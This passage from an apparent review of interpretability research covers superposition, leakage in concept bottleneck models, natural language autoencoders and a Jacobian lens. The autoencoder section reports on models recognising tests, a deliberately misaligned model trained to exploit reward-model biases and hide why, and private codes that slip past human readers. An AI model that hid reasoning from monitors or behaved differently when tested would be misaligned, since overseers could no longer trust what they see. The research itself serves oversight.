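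None of this rules out superposition in the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects to find it there but not among the neurons. The stream has far fewer dimensions, so it needs compression more, and superposition everywhere would create too much interference. Adler and Shavit's construction removes that interference with extra steps, but Linsefors doubts that such error correction is worthwhile in a real network. On this view, neurons compute a limited number of fairly distinct features, and the stream carries their outputs in superposition. That would reconcile most of the recent evidence with the toy model, which only stores features and doesn't compute new ones from them.

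### Connections between overlapping directions

Even if each neuron is readable, carrying many features in few dimensions still complicates the network's computation. The direct effect of one component on a later one depends on the dot product between the direction the first writes and the direction the second reads. When many features share the stream, few of these products are exactly zero. The same is true of the pentagon, where every feature has some weight on every other. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, call such a connection an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. They recall that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, many connections between features went unused across millions of tokens because the two features were never active together. A large weight between two features can therefore suggest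 a function that the model never carries out.

Similarly, a direction count can at best estimate how many features later layers could read from a vector with a given amount of interference. It doesn't show which features the layer computed, which it passed on from earlier layers, or whether later layers use them. A layer that copies its input unchanged has room for the same number of directions as one that combines features into new ones.

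Directions may not correspond one to one with features. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single steering vector that made a language model perform one of four tasks, depending only on the vector's length. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steered the model towards a different task, but whose sum steered it towards a third, unrelated task. These results show that later layers can respond to the same direction in several ways, which a count of nearly perpendicular directions would not capture. They don't show that the model normally stores four features along one line, because the vectors were optimised to have these effects.

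## Concept bottleneck models and the information that leaks through them

In a concept bottleneck model, researchers choose what certain units will represent before training, whereas in an ordinary network they have to work out what the neurons and directions represent. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained networks that first predict a set of named concepts, such as bone spurs in a knee X-ray, and then predict the label from those concepts alone. Any information used to predict the label therefore has to pass through the named units.

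### Predicting through named concepts

Let x be the input, c the true values of k concepts and y the label. A concept predictor g computes k scores, ĉ = g(x), and a label predictor f computes the answer, f(ĉ). To convert an existing design, Koh and colleagues resize one layer to k neurons and add a loss that pulls each neuron towards its concept. They compared three ways to train the two parts:

- Independent: g learns to predict the concepts, and f learns to predict the label from the true concepts.
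- Sequential: g learns first, and f then learns from g's scores.
- Joint: both learn together by minimising label loss + λ · concept loss.

One task was to grade arthritis from 0 to 3 in 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten clinical concepts. The other was to classify 11,788 bird photographs into 200 species, using 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour.

| Training | Typical error in arthritis grade | Species wrong | Bird attributes wrong |
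|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 9.3% (linear probe) |

The bottleneck did not worsen predictions on X-rays, but it reduced accuracy somewhat on birds. It lets a person correct the model at test time. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact, she can change that score, and f recomputes the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concepts with the annotated values. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. But in a joint model with λ = 0.01, replacing the scores with the true values slightly increased the error.

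### How one score can carry two attributes

Suppose the only concept is "has wings" and the label is "bird". A quarter of the animals are birds, a quarter are bats and half have no wings. A jointly trained model could give birds a concept score of 0.99, bats 0.90 and the rest 0.01. Both 0.99 and 0.90 count as yes, so the concept prediction is always right. But the label predictor can use a threshold of 0.95 to pick out every bird, even though the true concept doesn't distinguish birds from bats.

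The label has an entropy of 0.81 bits. The true concept provides 0.31 bits of information about the label and the score provides all 0.81, so 0.5 bits have leaked.

Leakage can cause the model to mislabel an input after someone corrects a concept value. Suppose a bat's wings are hard to see, and the model assigns "has wings" a value of 0.30. The label predictor outputs "not a bird", which happens to be right. If someone then sets "has wings" to 1, the output changes to "bird", which is wrong.

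### The experiments that exposed leakage

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained X-ray models with only one of the ten concepts. For reference, they also predicted the grade from that concept's true value. These reference predictions had errors of 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept, while the joint models had errors of 0.44 to 0.50, so the joint models' single concept score must have carried information beyond the concept itself. Independent and sequential models had errors much closer to the reference.

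Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that information leaks even with sequential training, where g never sees the label. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digits, then used "is a 4" and "is a 5" as the only concepts for predicting whether a digit was odd or even. Both concepts were always false, so accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%. A concept score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between yes and no, so it carries information about the image beyond whether the concept is true. The score for "is a 4" had a correlation of −0.72 with the main direction of variation among the images, and that direction alone predicted odd or even with 86% accuracy.

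In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues generated three independent numbers and asked whether at least two were positive. They trained a joint model with concepts for the signs of only two of them. The true signs of two numbers allow at most 75% accuracy, because the third number decides the answer whenever those two signs differ. The model exceeded 90%, and each of its two concept scores partly predicted the missing sign. Adding a spare unit for the missing concept didn't solve the problem, because the unit did not reliably learn that concept.

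### Measuring the leak

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define concepts-task leakage (CTL) for concept i as

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ;y) − I(cᵢ;y)] / H(y)),

and average it over the concepts. The "has wings" score has a CTL of 0.5/0.81, or 0.62. A companion measure, interconcept leakage, compares how much two scores reveal about each other with how much the true concepts do.

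A model can leak information even when its accuracy is perfect. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on images of simple shapes, and both predicted every concept and label correctly. When they replaced the predicted concept scores with the true concepts, one model still predicted every label correctly, but the other, trained with a smaller λ, fell 67 percentage points below a label predictor trained on true concepts. Across eight datasets, the correlation between CTL and this kind of drop in accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. Leakage usually increased when the concepts were insufficient for the task or the label predictor was too simple, and raising λ never removed it entirely.

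Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, measure all the scores together:

I(y;ĉ|c) = H(y|c) − H(y|ĉ,c).

Makonnen and colleagues measure leakage as the information the scores add about the label once the true concepts are known. This measure can detect information spread over several scores, as in the scrambled colour code, which an average over single concepts would miss. They estimate its two entropies with two classifiers, so the result is usable information, meaning what those classifiers can extract. On artificial data, the estimates generally fell as they reduced the leakage they had built in, though a few were negative, which is impossible for the true quantity.

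A model can have a low leakage score without using its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a leakage score (CTL) of 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck model and 0.098 for a concept embedding model, which represents each concept with a vector instead of one number. An energy-based model scored 0.002 because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts.

A model that responds well to corrections may still leak information. Training for concept embedding models often includes corrections. Parisini and colleagues found that, on two of five datasets, the vectors an accurate correction would select held more information about the label than the alternatives did. In those cases, a correction may help partly because the vector it selects contains this extra information.

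### Limiting the information in the concepts

In February 2026, Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, applied the information bottleneck principle to the concept layer. Their model computes an internal representation Z from the input X, then the concept scores C, then the label Y. (C here means the model's scores, not the true concepts.) Training maximises

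I(Z;C) + I(C;Y) − β I(X;C).

A conventional bottleneck would penalise I(X;Z). This would also limit the information in the concepts, because I(X;C) cannot exceed I(X;Z) by the data processing inequality. Galliamov and colleagues prefer to limit I(X;C) directly, since C is the layer that people read, whatever the capacity of Z. They call this the stronger constraint, but limiting Z to the same number of bits is at least as strict. The practical advantage of limiting C is that Z can keep enough information to recognise the concepts.

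Two small heads implement the limit by predicting a mean and a standard deviation for each concept score. The model then adds random noise with that standard deviation before passing the score to the label predictor. One version of the training loss adds β times an estimate of I(X;C) to the usual label and concept losses. The other replaces the mutual information with a bound made of entropies and prediction losses. In that bound, β appears only in the factor 1 − β on the concept terms, so there is no separate penalty on I(X;C).

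The table shows results on the bird photographs for the version with the estimated penalty. "Soft" models pass on scores, and "hard" models pass on only yes or no. IntCEM is a concept embedding model trained with simulated corrections. The Oracle Impurity Score (OIS) measures how much better small networks can predict the other concepts from a learned concept than from its true value.

| Model | Species accuracy, before → after | OIS, before → after |
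|---|---|---|
| Soft, joint | 70.8% → 72.6% | 4.69 → 2.00 |
| Hard, joint | 65.0% → 65.5% | 4.31 → 2.56 |
| Hard, independent | 64.4% → 69.1% | 3.77 → 3.69 |
| IntCEM | 75.9% → 77.3% | 8.74 → 6.07 |

A network without concepts reached 91.9%. On a set of animal photographs, the two versions changed accuracy by between −1.3 and +0.3 points. On a third, more varied dataset, the soft joint model rose from 79.7% to 86.0%, almost matching a network without concepts on the same data. Training length mattered more on the birds, where ten times as many epochs raised the unregularised soft joint model from 70.8% to 79.5%. The penalty added a further 1.5 points.

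The leakage results are less reliable. Parisini and colleagues found that OIS is well above zero even for hard models without leakage, varies widely when measured repeatedly on the same model, and cannot detect extra information about the label. The table also casts doubt on the results, because the regularised soft model scores lower than the hard independent one, whose concepts cannot carry fine detail. Removing the most predictive half of the concepts raised the regularised soft model's score from 2.00 to 13.23, so the penalty did not make up for missing concepts.

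Correcting concepts seemed to work better with the penalty. As Galliamov and colleagues corrected more groups of concepts, the regularised models improved steadily, while the soft joint model's accuracy dipped partway through. For birds, accuracy averaged over the whole sequence of corrections was 54.4% without the penalty and 64.6% with it. Both averages are lower than the same models' reported accuracy before any correction, which is hard to reconcile with the regularised models' steady improvement.

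It's also unclear whether limiting I(X;C) produced these gains. Standard concept bottleneck models compressed the input more than their regularised versions did. Galliamov and colleagues suggest that the standard models "over-compress" and lose useful features. IntCEM showed the intended pattern, but a test of six values of β was inconclusive. The added noise might explain part of the benefit, because it blurs small differences between scores.

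A more basic limitation is that the objective rewards information about the label whether or not that information belongs to the concept. At β = 0.5, the value used in the experiments, the leaky "has wings" score lowers the label loss by 0.5 bits compared with a clean score that gives every winged animal 0.99. It raises the information penalty by 0.25 bits and the concept loss by about 0.03, so training would still favour it.

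*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) fits the problem better by penalising I(Zⱼ;X|Cⱼ), the information each unit Zⱼ carries about the input beyond its true concept Cⱼ. The loss compares the unit's actual distribution with one predicted from the true concept alone. It would therefore penalise a model for giving two winged animals different values, such as 0.90 and 0.99, but not for giving different values to animals with and without wings.

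### Hard concepts, better concepts and their cost

The simplest way to prevent leakage is to round every concept score to yes or no. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data whose concepts had nothing to do with the label. Accuracy was high with the unrounded (soft) scores and fell to about 50% with the rounded (hard) ones, as it should when the concepts are irrelevant. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) also describes hard concepts as preventing leakage but weakening predictions. Rounding also discards uncertainty, since 0.51 and 0.99 both become yes.

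Reducing leakage lowers accuracy more when the concepts leave out more of what the task requires. Almudévar and colleagues tested a task in which the concepts were poor predictors of the label, an object's shape. A standard model was 99.9% accurate. With their strongest penalty, the measured leakage fell from 28.1% to 0.0% of the uncertainty about an unlisted attribute, and accuracy fell to 24.9%. Models that predicted from binary concepts were about as inaccurate. On birds, where the concepts are more informative, the strongest penalty reduced accuracy only from 77.6% to 73.5%.

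Better-specified concepts could avoid this loss, but someone has to identify and annotate them. Parisini and colleagues recommend first training label predictors on the true concepts. If even flexible predictors do poorly and no further annotations are available, they consider the task unsuitable for this approach. Even a complete list of concepts may not be enough. In Margeloiu and colleagues' X-ray experiment, predicting from all ten true concepts gave an error of 0.16, but the best bottleneck models had an error of 0.42 because they had to detect the concepts themselves.

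*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that models should instead keep useful leakage and separate it from the named concepts. With only 22 bird concepts, a non-leaky model was 47.6% accurate. A hybrid with 500 extra unnamed units reached 73.3% and predicted the concepts almost equally well. Training also penalized the hybrid's errors in predicting labels after it received the true concepts, so it learned to use them, and correcting its concepts still improved its answers. For a typical species, 4.3 of the five units it weighted most heavily were also in the non-leaky model's top five, about the same overlap as between two non-leaky models. This is good evidence that a leaky model can still be corrected. But the extra 26 points of accuracy came with 500 units that have no stated meaning, so the named concepts explain only part of the answer.

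Even a hard concept with no measured leakage may not represent what it is named after. Rounding limits a unit to one bit but doesn't determine what that bit represents. Margeloiu and colleagues made heatmaps for the concept "wing pattern" and found that both joint and independent models responded to the whole bird, though they caution that heatmap methods may be unsuited to these models. The annotations could encourage this, because Koh and colleagues gave all birds of a species the same attributes by majority vote. A network could therefore predict "black wings" by recognising a crow from its beak. Changing only the wings in a picture could reveal this substitution, even if concept accuracy on ordinary photographs is high.

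Many hard units can also carry a lot of information. The 112 bird attributes can carry up to 112 bits, while naming one of 200 species takes at most 7.6. Mahinpei and colleagues divided digit images with 100 random boundaries and treated the side each image fell on as a yes-or-no concept. These meaningless concepts predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 78% accuracy, compared with 92% from their soft scores. Restricting a channel to discrete symbols therefore does not guarantee that it carries only the intended meaning. Explanations written in words can also contain hidden codes.

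## Explaining activations by squeezing them through text

A concept bottleneck model needs a list of concepts written in advance, but a natural language autoencoder (NLA) uses free text. One language model describes an activation in English, and another tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues developed the method at Anthropic and published it in May 2026 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

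### The verbalizer and the reconstructor

Both parts start as copies of the target model, the one whose activations the researchers want to explain. The target itself stays fixed. For an activation h, the round trip works as follows:

1. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt asking it to describe a vector. The prompt contains a placeholder token, and h, rescaled, replaces that token's initial vector. The verbalizer then writes an explanation z of at most about 500 tokens.
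2. The reconstructor, which has only the target's layers up to the one that h came from, reads z inside another fixed prompt. A learned matrix and a constant convert its activation at the last token into an estimate ĥ.
3. The error is the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖², with h scaled to length 1. The method therefore ignores how long the original activation was.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the fraction of variance explained,

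FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the mean activation. Always guessing the mean gives 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1.

Plain copies of the target do not work, because a model that has never been given an activation in place of a word writes nonsense about it. Training therefore begins with a warm start, in which Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text that break off at random points and lists the features a language model would probably use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to write these summaries from the activation at the end of each snippet, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. This gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. Claude sees only the text, not the activation, so its summaries are guesses about what the target represents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

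The next stage is reinforcement learning, because ordinary gradient descent cannot pass the error back through the verbalizer's separate word choices. For the open models, the verbalizer generates several explanations of the same activation, and training makes the ones with the smallest reconstruction error more likely. The reconstructor keeps learning by ordinary regression at the same time. By the end of training, FVE reached 0.6 to 0.8 for the three Claude models in the study.

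A penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting into unreadable text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes it as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the verbalizer's current next-token probabilities and those it had after the warm start. The penalty keeps the explanations close to the style of Claude's summaries, but it does not check whether they are true.

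### How many bits the text can carry

A text of 500 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, can carry at most 500 × log₂ 100,000, or about 8,300 bits. Fluent text carries less because it is partly predictable. If each token adds 3 bits given the ones before it, the total is 1,500 bits. Some of those bits are unrelated to h because the verbalizer picks its words partly at random.

The number of bits needed depends on how the activations vary. Suppose they have d independent Gaussian dimensions with equal variance. Rate–distortion theory, the part of information theory that covers lossy compression, then gives a minimum of

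½ log₂[1/(1 − FVE)] bits per dimension.

An FVE of 0.35 requires 0.31 bits per dimension, and an FVE of 0.75 requires 1 bit per dimension, or 4,096 bits for 4,096 dimensions. That is within the 8,300-bit limit, but 1,500 bits would allow an FVE of only 0.40.

Real activations are much easier to compress, because their dimensions are correlated and a few directions account for much of the variance. For example, if 100 of the 4,096 directions share 80% of the variance equally, encoding only those 100 at 2 bits each gives an FVE of 0.75 with 200 bits.

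In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor for Qwen3-8B, a model with 4,096 dimensions and a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, and gave it only the last 12 tokens of the original text. Twelve tokens carry at most 206 bits, which would limit FVE to 0.07 if the dimensions were independent and equally variable. The reconstructor reached 0.64, so the activations are far from this idealised case.

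An FVE of 0.75 therefore does not mean that an explanation conveys three quarters of what the model represents. Much of the score may come from describing how the text ends. A plan or suspicion that occupies a direction with little variance hardly affects the score, even if the model's next action depends on it.

### Turning a rabbit into a mouse

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested some explanations by intervening on the target. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," which the model usually completes with a line ending in "rabbit". The explanation of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and had the reconstructor turn both versions into vectors. Then they added the difference Δ to the original activation at the line break:

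h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖.

When the strength α was high enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. About half of the attempts succeeded, and some completions were odd.

This is causal evidence that the direction matters for the rhyme. It is weaker evidence that the explanation described a plan. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the edited text contained the word "mouse", so the vector may simply have promoted that word. When they replaced the whole activation with the edited reconstruction, the rhyme did not change. The same replacement did change the rhyme in Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located the planning.

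In another experiment, the edit did not name the outcome. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. Changing "rewarded" to "penalised" in the explanation produced a vector that made odd answers more common than a random vector did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the explanation captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld object that the edit would have the same effect if the explanation had instead captured a representation of the instructions or a disposition towards a particular output. The original behaviour is also fragile and does not seem to occur through Anthropic's public interface.

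### False details

Explanations often contain confabulations, which are fluent claims with invented details. Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), describes an explanation that attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that did not contain it. Another explanation, of a passage about Korean history, named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned.

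Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model check the claims in explanations of ordinary text. Claims about themes were right more often than claims about details, and most false claims were at least related to the passage. True claims were also more likely to recur in the explanations of neighbouring tokens. The researchers therefore recommend reading explanations for repeated themes and confirming important findings by other methods.

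That advice is sensible, but these checks cover only claims about the text. Readers can't verify a claim about the model's reasoning against a transcript. Repetition is also weaker evidence for such claims, since the verbalizer could make the same mistake at every token.

### Signs that a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Developers worry about it because a model may behave better in tests than in real use. To look for unspoken awareness, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues explained the activations at 50 random tokens in each of Opus 4.6's transcripts and flagged the transcript if any explanation referred to a test. Sampling saves compute, since the verbalizer writes hundreds of tokens for every activation.

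According to Anthropic, this flagged 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions in coding, although the model never mentioned being tested. It flagged 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and less than 1% of ordinary conversations. When researchers rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to look more realistic, the flagged share fell or stayed the same in every test. Steering the model towards or away from representations of testing moved the share in the expected direction.

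These results show that the explanations track some difference between tests and real use. Šekrst and Geld argue that the results do not show that the model believes it is being tested, because a state that encodes artificial wording or benchmark formatting would respond to the same changes. Either state is a warning sign for a developer who only wants to know whether the model can tell tests from real use.

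Explanations can also miss a model's awareness that it is being tested, even when the model states it outright. In a scenario that gives the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, its written reasoning showed this awareness more often than the explanations did. Even the explanations for tokens next to an explicit remark about being tested did not mention it.

### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

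The most practical test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had deliberately misaligned. They first trained it on invented documents about an Oxford study, which listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide why it did so. An auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then questioned the model and tried to find the common cause of its odd behaviour.

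| Tools, without access to the training data | Audits that found the cause |
|---|---|
| With an NLA | 12–15% |
| Without an NLA, including other interpretability tools | Under 3% |

The NLA clearly helped, though most audits still failed. It helped the agent connect the odd behaviours it found, but not find significantly more of them. When the agent could search only the pretraining text, it often found the invented documents there almost immediately, and the NLA gave no benefit. With access to all the training data, the agent looked mainly at the later stages of training, and the NLA raised its success rate.

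The result is less clear evidence of what the activations encode. The NLA's own training data did not include the invented documents, but its verbalizer began as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already contained knowledge of them. The verbalizer could have decoded only chocolate from an activation and filled in the study from its weights. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbalizer may infer things that the activation does not encode. An auditor may not care where a correct clue comes from, but it matters to a researcher who wants to know what the model was computing at that token. Researchers could separate what comes from the activation from what comes from the weights by training a verbalizer from a copy of the model that was not trained on the documents.

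### What a successful reconstruction proves

A good reconstruction shows that the explanation contains enough information for this reconstructor to recover most of the activation's variance. The objective doesn't require the sentences to be true, or even readable. In early runs without the warm start, some verbalizers produced garbled text while the fraction of variance explained (FVE) went up.

Suppose that, in the box of four objects, the verbalizer writes "blue" for every red object and "red" for every blue one, and the reconstructor has learned to swap the words back. Reconstruction is perfect, although every claim about colour is false. Denamganaï (2026) proves more generally in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that if the verbalizer's words change in any consistent way and the reconstructor reverses the change, every reconstruction score stays the same. No reconstruction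 score can therefore guarantee that a human reader will learn the truth.

A false claim can also persist because the reconstructor doesn't use it. If the verbalizer adds that the red square is made of wood, the claim takes up space but doesn't otherwise harm the reconstruction. Denamganaï cites an experiment in which an NLA began training with deliberately implausible descriptions. By the end, it reconstructed activations nearly as well as a standard NLA, but only about a tenth as many of its claims were plausible.

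Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that reconstruction favours true claims to some extent. Deleting true claims from an explanation hurt reconstruction more, on average, than deleting false ones. But false claims related to the passage also helped more than unrelated ones, and Šekrst and Geld conclude that claims help reconstruction by being close to the right region of activation space. True claims help because they are usually the closest. This would explain why the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training while FVE improved.

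*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested individual claims in explanations from a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. Dingeto replaced one specific claim at a time with a false alternative and measured the drop in a reconstruction score, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The unedited explanations scored 0.84. Of 1,517 claims, only 2.1% lowered the score by more than 0.05 when changed, and only 4.2% lowered it by more than 0.02. The score stayed high when Dingeto paraphrased the explanations but collapsed when he masked the content words, so it seems to depend on the general subject.

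The 2% is a lower bound because the test has low sensitivity. In a related control, it detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Probes recovered the specific facts about a third as well as the general subject, so many of those facts may have been missing from the activation. The verbalizer would then have had to omit them or guess.

### Private codes

Like the scores in a concept bottleneck model, free text can leak information that its words do not express. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing explanations, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. FVE fell only slightly each time, and the gap did not grow during training. These results are good evidence against codes based on word order or unusual phrasing. But the tests would not reveal the swapped colours, because a French translation of "blue" is still the wrong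 colour, and the reconstructor may still read it as red.

Dingeto found codes of this kind in small models trained on artificial stories and marketplace scenes. Each text filled the slots of a template, so the true content was always known. In all five runs with standard training, the reconstructor came to depend on false claims. To check whether the verbalizer and reconstructor had developed a private convention, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one that had never seen that verbalizer's output. In the slots with codes, the share of claims that affected reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims still worked with the new reconstructor. One code used a slot whose true value appeared only later in the text, so the activation could not have contained it.

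Denamganaï tried a similar replacement with released NLAs for larger models and got mixed results. For Qwen2.5-7B, a reconstructor from a different model family reconstructed activations from the explanations as well as the original did, but for Gemma 3 12B the original did better in some tests. Private codes are therefore a real possibility, but they do not explain most of the false claims seen so far.

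### Can a reader tell a true account from a false one?

An explanation's value for oversight depends on how much a reader learns from it. Denamganaï wrote a true account of each of about 90 conversations per model, then made false versions by changing one or two details. Each reader's score is on a scale where 0% matches a baseline with shuffled evidence and 100% is a perfect ranking. Readers of Qwen's explanations scored 58% to 74% when they only had to identify the right conversation. When a language model reading the explanations had to choose between the true account and the false versions, it scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma. The same reader scored 92% to 100% with the transcript.

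The comparison is somewhat unfair to NLAs, because all of these questions can be answered from the transcript, while a single activation need not contain every detail. Denamganaï therefore also asked whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer, which can't be determined from the transcript, and established the truth by rerunning the model without the hint. A linear probe could find this information in the activation, but the explanations never mentioned the hint, and readers recovered little of the information from them.

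Activation oracles, an alternative to NLAs, are language models that answer a researcher's question about an activation, such as whether the model recognises a test. They are trained on questions with known answers, not to reconstruct the activation. In Denamganaï's comparison with close rivals, the oracle's answers to a general request scored 19%, and the logit lens scored at most 7%.

Direct questions are convenient, but they can suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider an unprompted statement that the user seems Russian stronger evidence than an oracle's "yes" when asked whether the user seems Russian. In their tests, simply rewording the question changed oracle scores by about 10%. They also turned NLA verbalizers into oracles, which did better than oracles that had no earlier training on activations. However, training a model to reproduce the tokens before an activation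 takes less compute and often prepared it just as well.

### Rewarding true claims

Bazzani and Mossing (a co-author of the original paper) tried to reduce false claims by adding a reward for accuracy. A language model judged accuracy by comparing each explanation with the text and with sampled continuations. Using this reward throughout training made the explanations vague and hedged. Claims became substantially more accurate when the researchers used it only for 50 iterations after the usual 500, with little decline on other measures, except that the explanations revealed artificially injected concepts less often.

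Their tests also provide some of the best evidence that explanations can be useful. They removed documents that gave the answer away, then asked Qwen3-8B to guess a writer's native language, a blogger's age group or the period of a book. For almost every wording of the question, the model was more accurate when it read explanations of its own activations than when it read the original text. The verbalizer therefore had access to information in the activations that the model did not report when asked directly.

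Longer training did not always improve the explanations. All the scores that Bazzani and Mossing tracked rose sharply in the first 100 iterations. After that, explanations became worse at revealing a book's period and the method behind a mathematical answer, even though reconstruction kept improving. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that results on their own tests generally improved as FVE rose, so whether better reconstruction comes with better explanations depends on what the explanations are meant to reveal.

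Dingeto proposes changing the target model instead by training it to keep chosen content easy for a linear probe to read. In the artificial scenes, new verbalizers then described that content almost perfectly, and the codes disappeared. In Pythia-160M, a small language model, the share of stated words that were true rose from 6% to about 45%, but a probe was still more reliable than the text.

Yet patching the activations that held this content barely changed the model's behaviour. The content could be read from the activations, but the model hardly used it, as with the count in the final object tokens of Huang and Chang's network. An accurate explanation of such an activation could reach a high FVE and still reveal nothing about how the model produced its output.

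## A small set of verbalizable representations in Claude and how its capacity was measured

A natural language autoencoder is trained to reconstruct as much of an activation as possible, whether or not the content affects the model's behaviour. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) instead searched Anthropic's Claude models for directions in the residual stream that make a model more likely to say a particular word, immediately or later in the text. They call representations along these directions verbalizable. They report that only a few are active at once and that they account for little of an activation's variance, yet much of the model's unspoken reasoning depends on them.

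### A lens made of average effects

Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in an activation affects the model's final vectors. Let h_ℓ,t be the residual stream at layer ℓ and token position t, and let h_final,t′ be the final vector at the same position or a later one. The Jacobian of the second with respect to the first is a table of slopes. Each entry gives the change in one number of the final vector per unit of change in one number of the earlier vector, for very small changes. Gurnee and colleagues average these tables over positions and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens, which gives one matrix per layer:

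J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], over prompts, t and t′ ≥ t.

To read an activation, the lens replaces all the remaining layers with this matrix and then applies the model's own last steps:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)).

Here W_U is the unembedding matrix, and norm is the rescaling the model applies just before it. The result is a score for every token in the vocabulary, and researchers look at the highest-scoring tokens. Each row of W_U J_ℓ is the lens vector for one token. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) explains that, to a first approximation, moving an activation along this vector raises the token's score more, averaged over contexts, than moving it the same distance in any other direction.

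The averaging is meant to separate a general tendency to produce a word from the activation's effect in one prompt, but it also hides effects that cancel out across prompts. In the scrambled colour code, where the colour is cs times s, raising cs makes "red" more likely for squares and less likely for discs. If squares and discs are equally common, the average slope is zero, so the lens misses cs even though every answer depends on it.

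The formula becomes the logit lens when J_ℓ is the identity matrix. Gurnee and colleagues compared the Jacobian lens with the logit lens and the tuned lens on six sets of prompts where the model has to work out an unstated intermediate. One prompt reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and the intermediate is "spider". The Jacobian lens recovered the intermediates best on all six sets, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two of them. The Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token. Gurnee and colleagues consider this an advantage, because the tuned lens often skips the intermediate and shows the final answer.

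Gurnee and colleagues mainly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5. Readouts from the first third of its layers are mostly noise. Coherent words appear at about 38% of the model's depth, and after about 92% the readout becomes a prediction of the next token. They call the layers between these two points the workspace layers.

### Sparse sums of lens vectors

The vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so the lens vectors can span the whole stream, and any activation can be written as a weighted sum of them in many ways. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of weighted sums of at most k lens vectors, with no negative weights and with k usually set to 25 or less. An activation's J-space component is the nearest point in this set, which a search algorithm approximates. Subtracting that component from the activation leaves the remainder.

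For the pentagon of five directions in two dimensions, the permitted points form only five rays when k = 1 but fill the entire plane when k = 2, because sums of neighbouring directions reach every point between them. Even with k = 1, a vector halfway between two neighbouring rays has 65% of its squared length along either of them. A set of directions can therefore explain a good deal of variance just because it contains many directions, so any measurement needs a comparison with random directions.

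### Active vectors and share of variance

Occupancy is the number of lens vectors that describe an activation better than chance would. To measure it, Gurnee and colleagues increased the number of lens vectors in the sum and recorded how much each addition improved the reconstruction. They did the same with an equally large set of random directions, and took occupancy to be the point at which one more lens vector helps less than one more random direction. It was near zero in the first third of the layers and had a median of about 25 in the workspace layers, though it varied with the text. The figure depends on how the random directions are drawn. Activations lie more along some directions than others, so random directions drawn to match that pattern would improve the reconstruction more than directions drawn evenly, and the measured occupancy would be lower.

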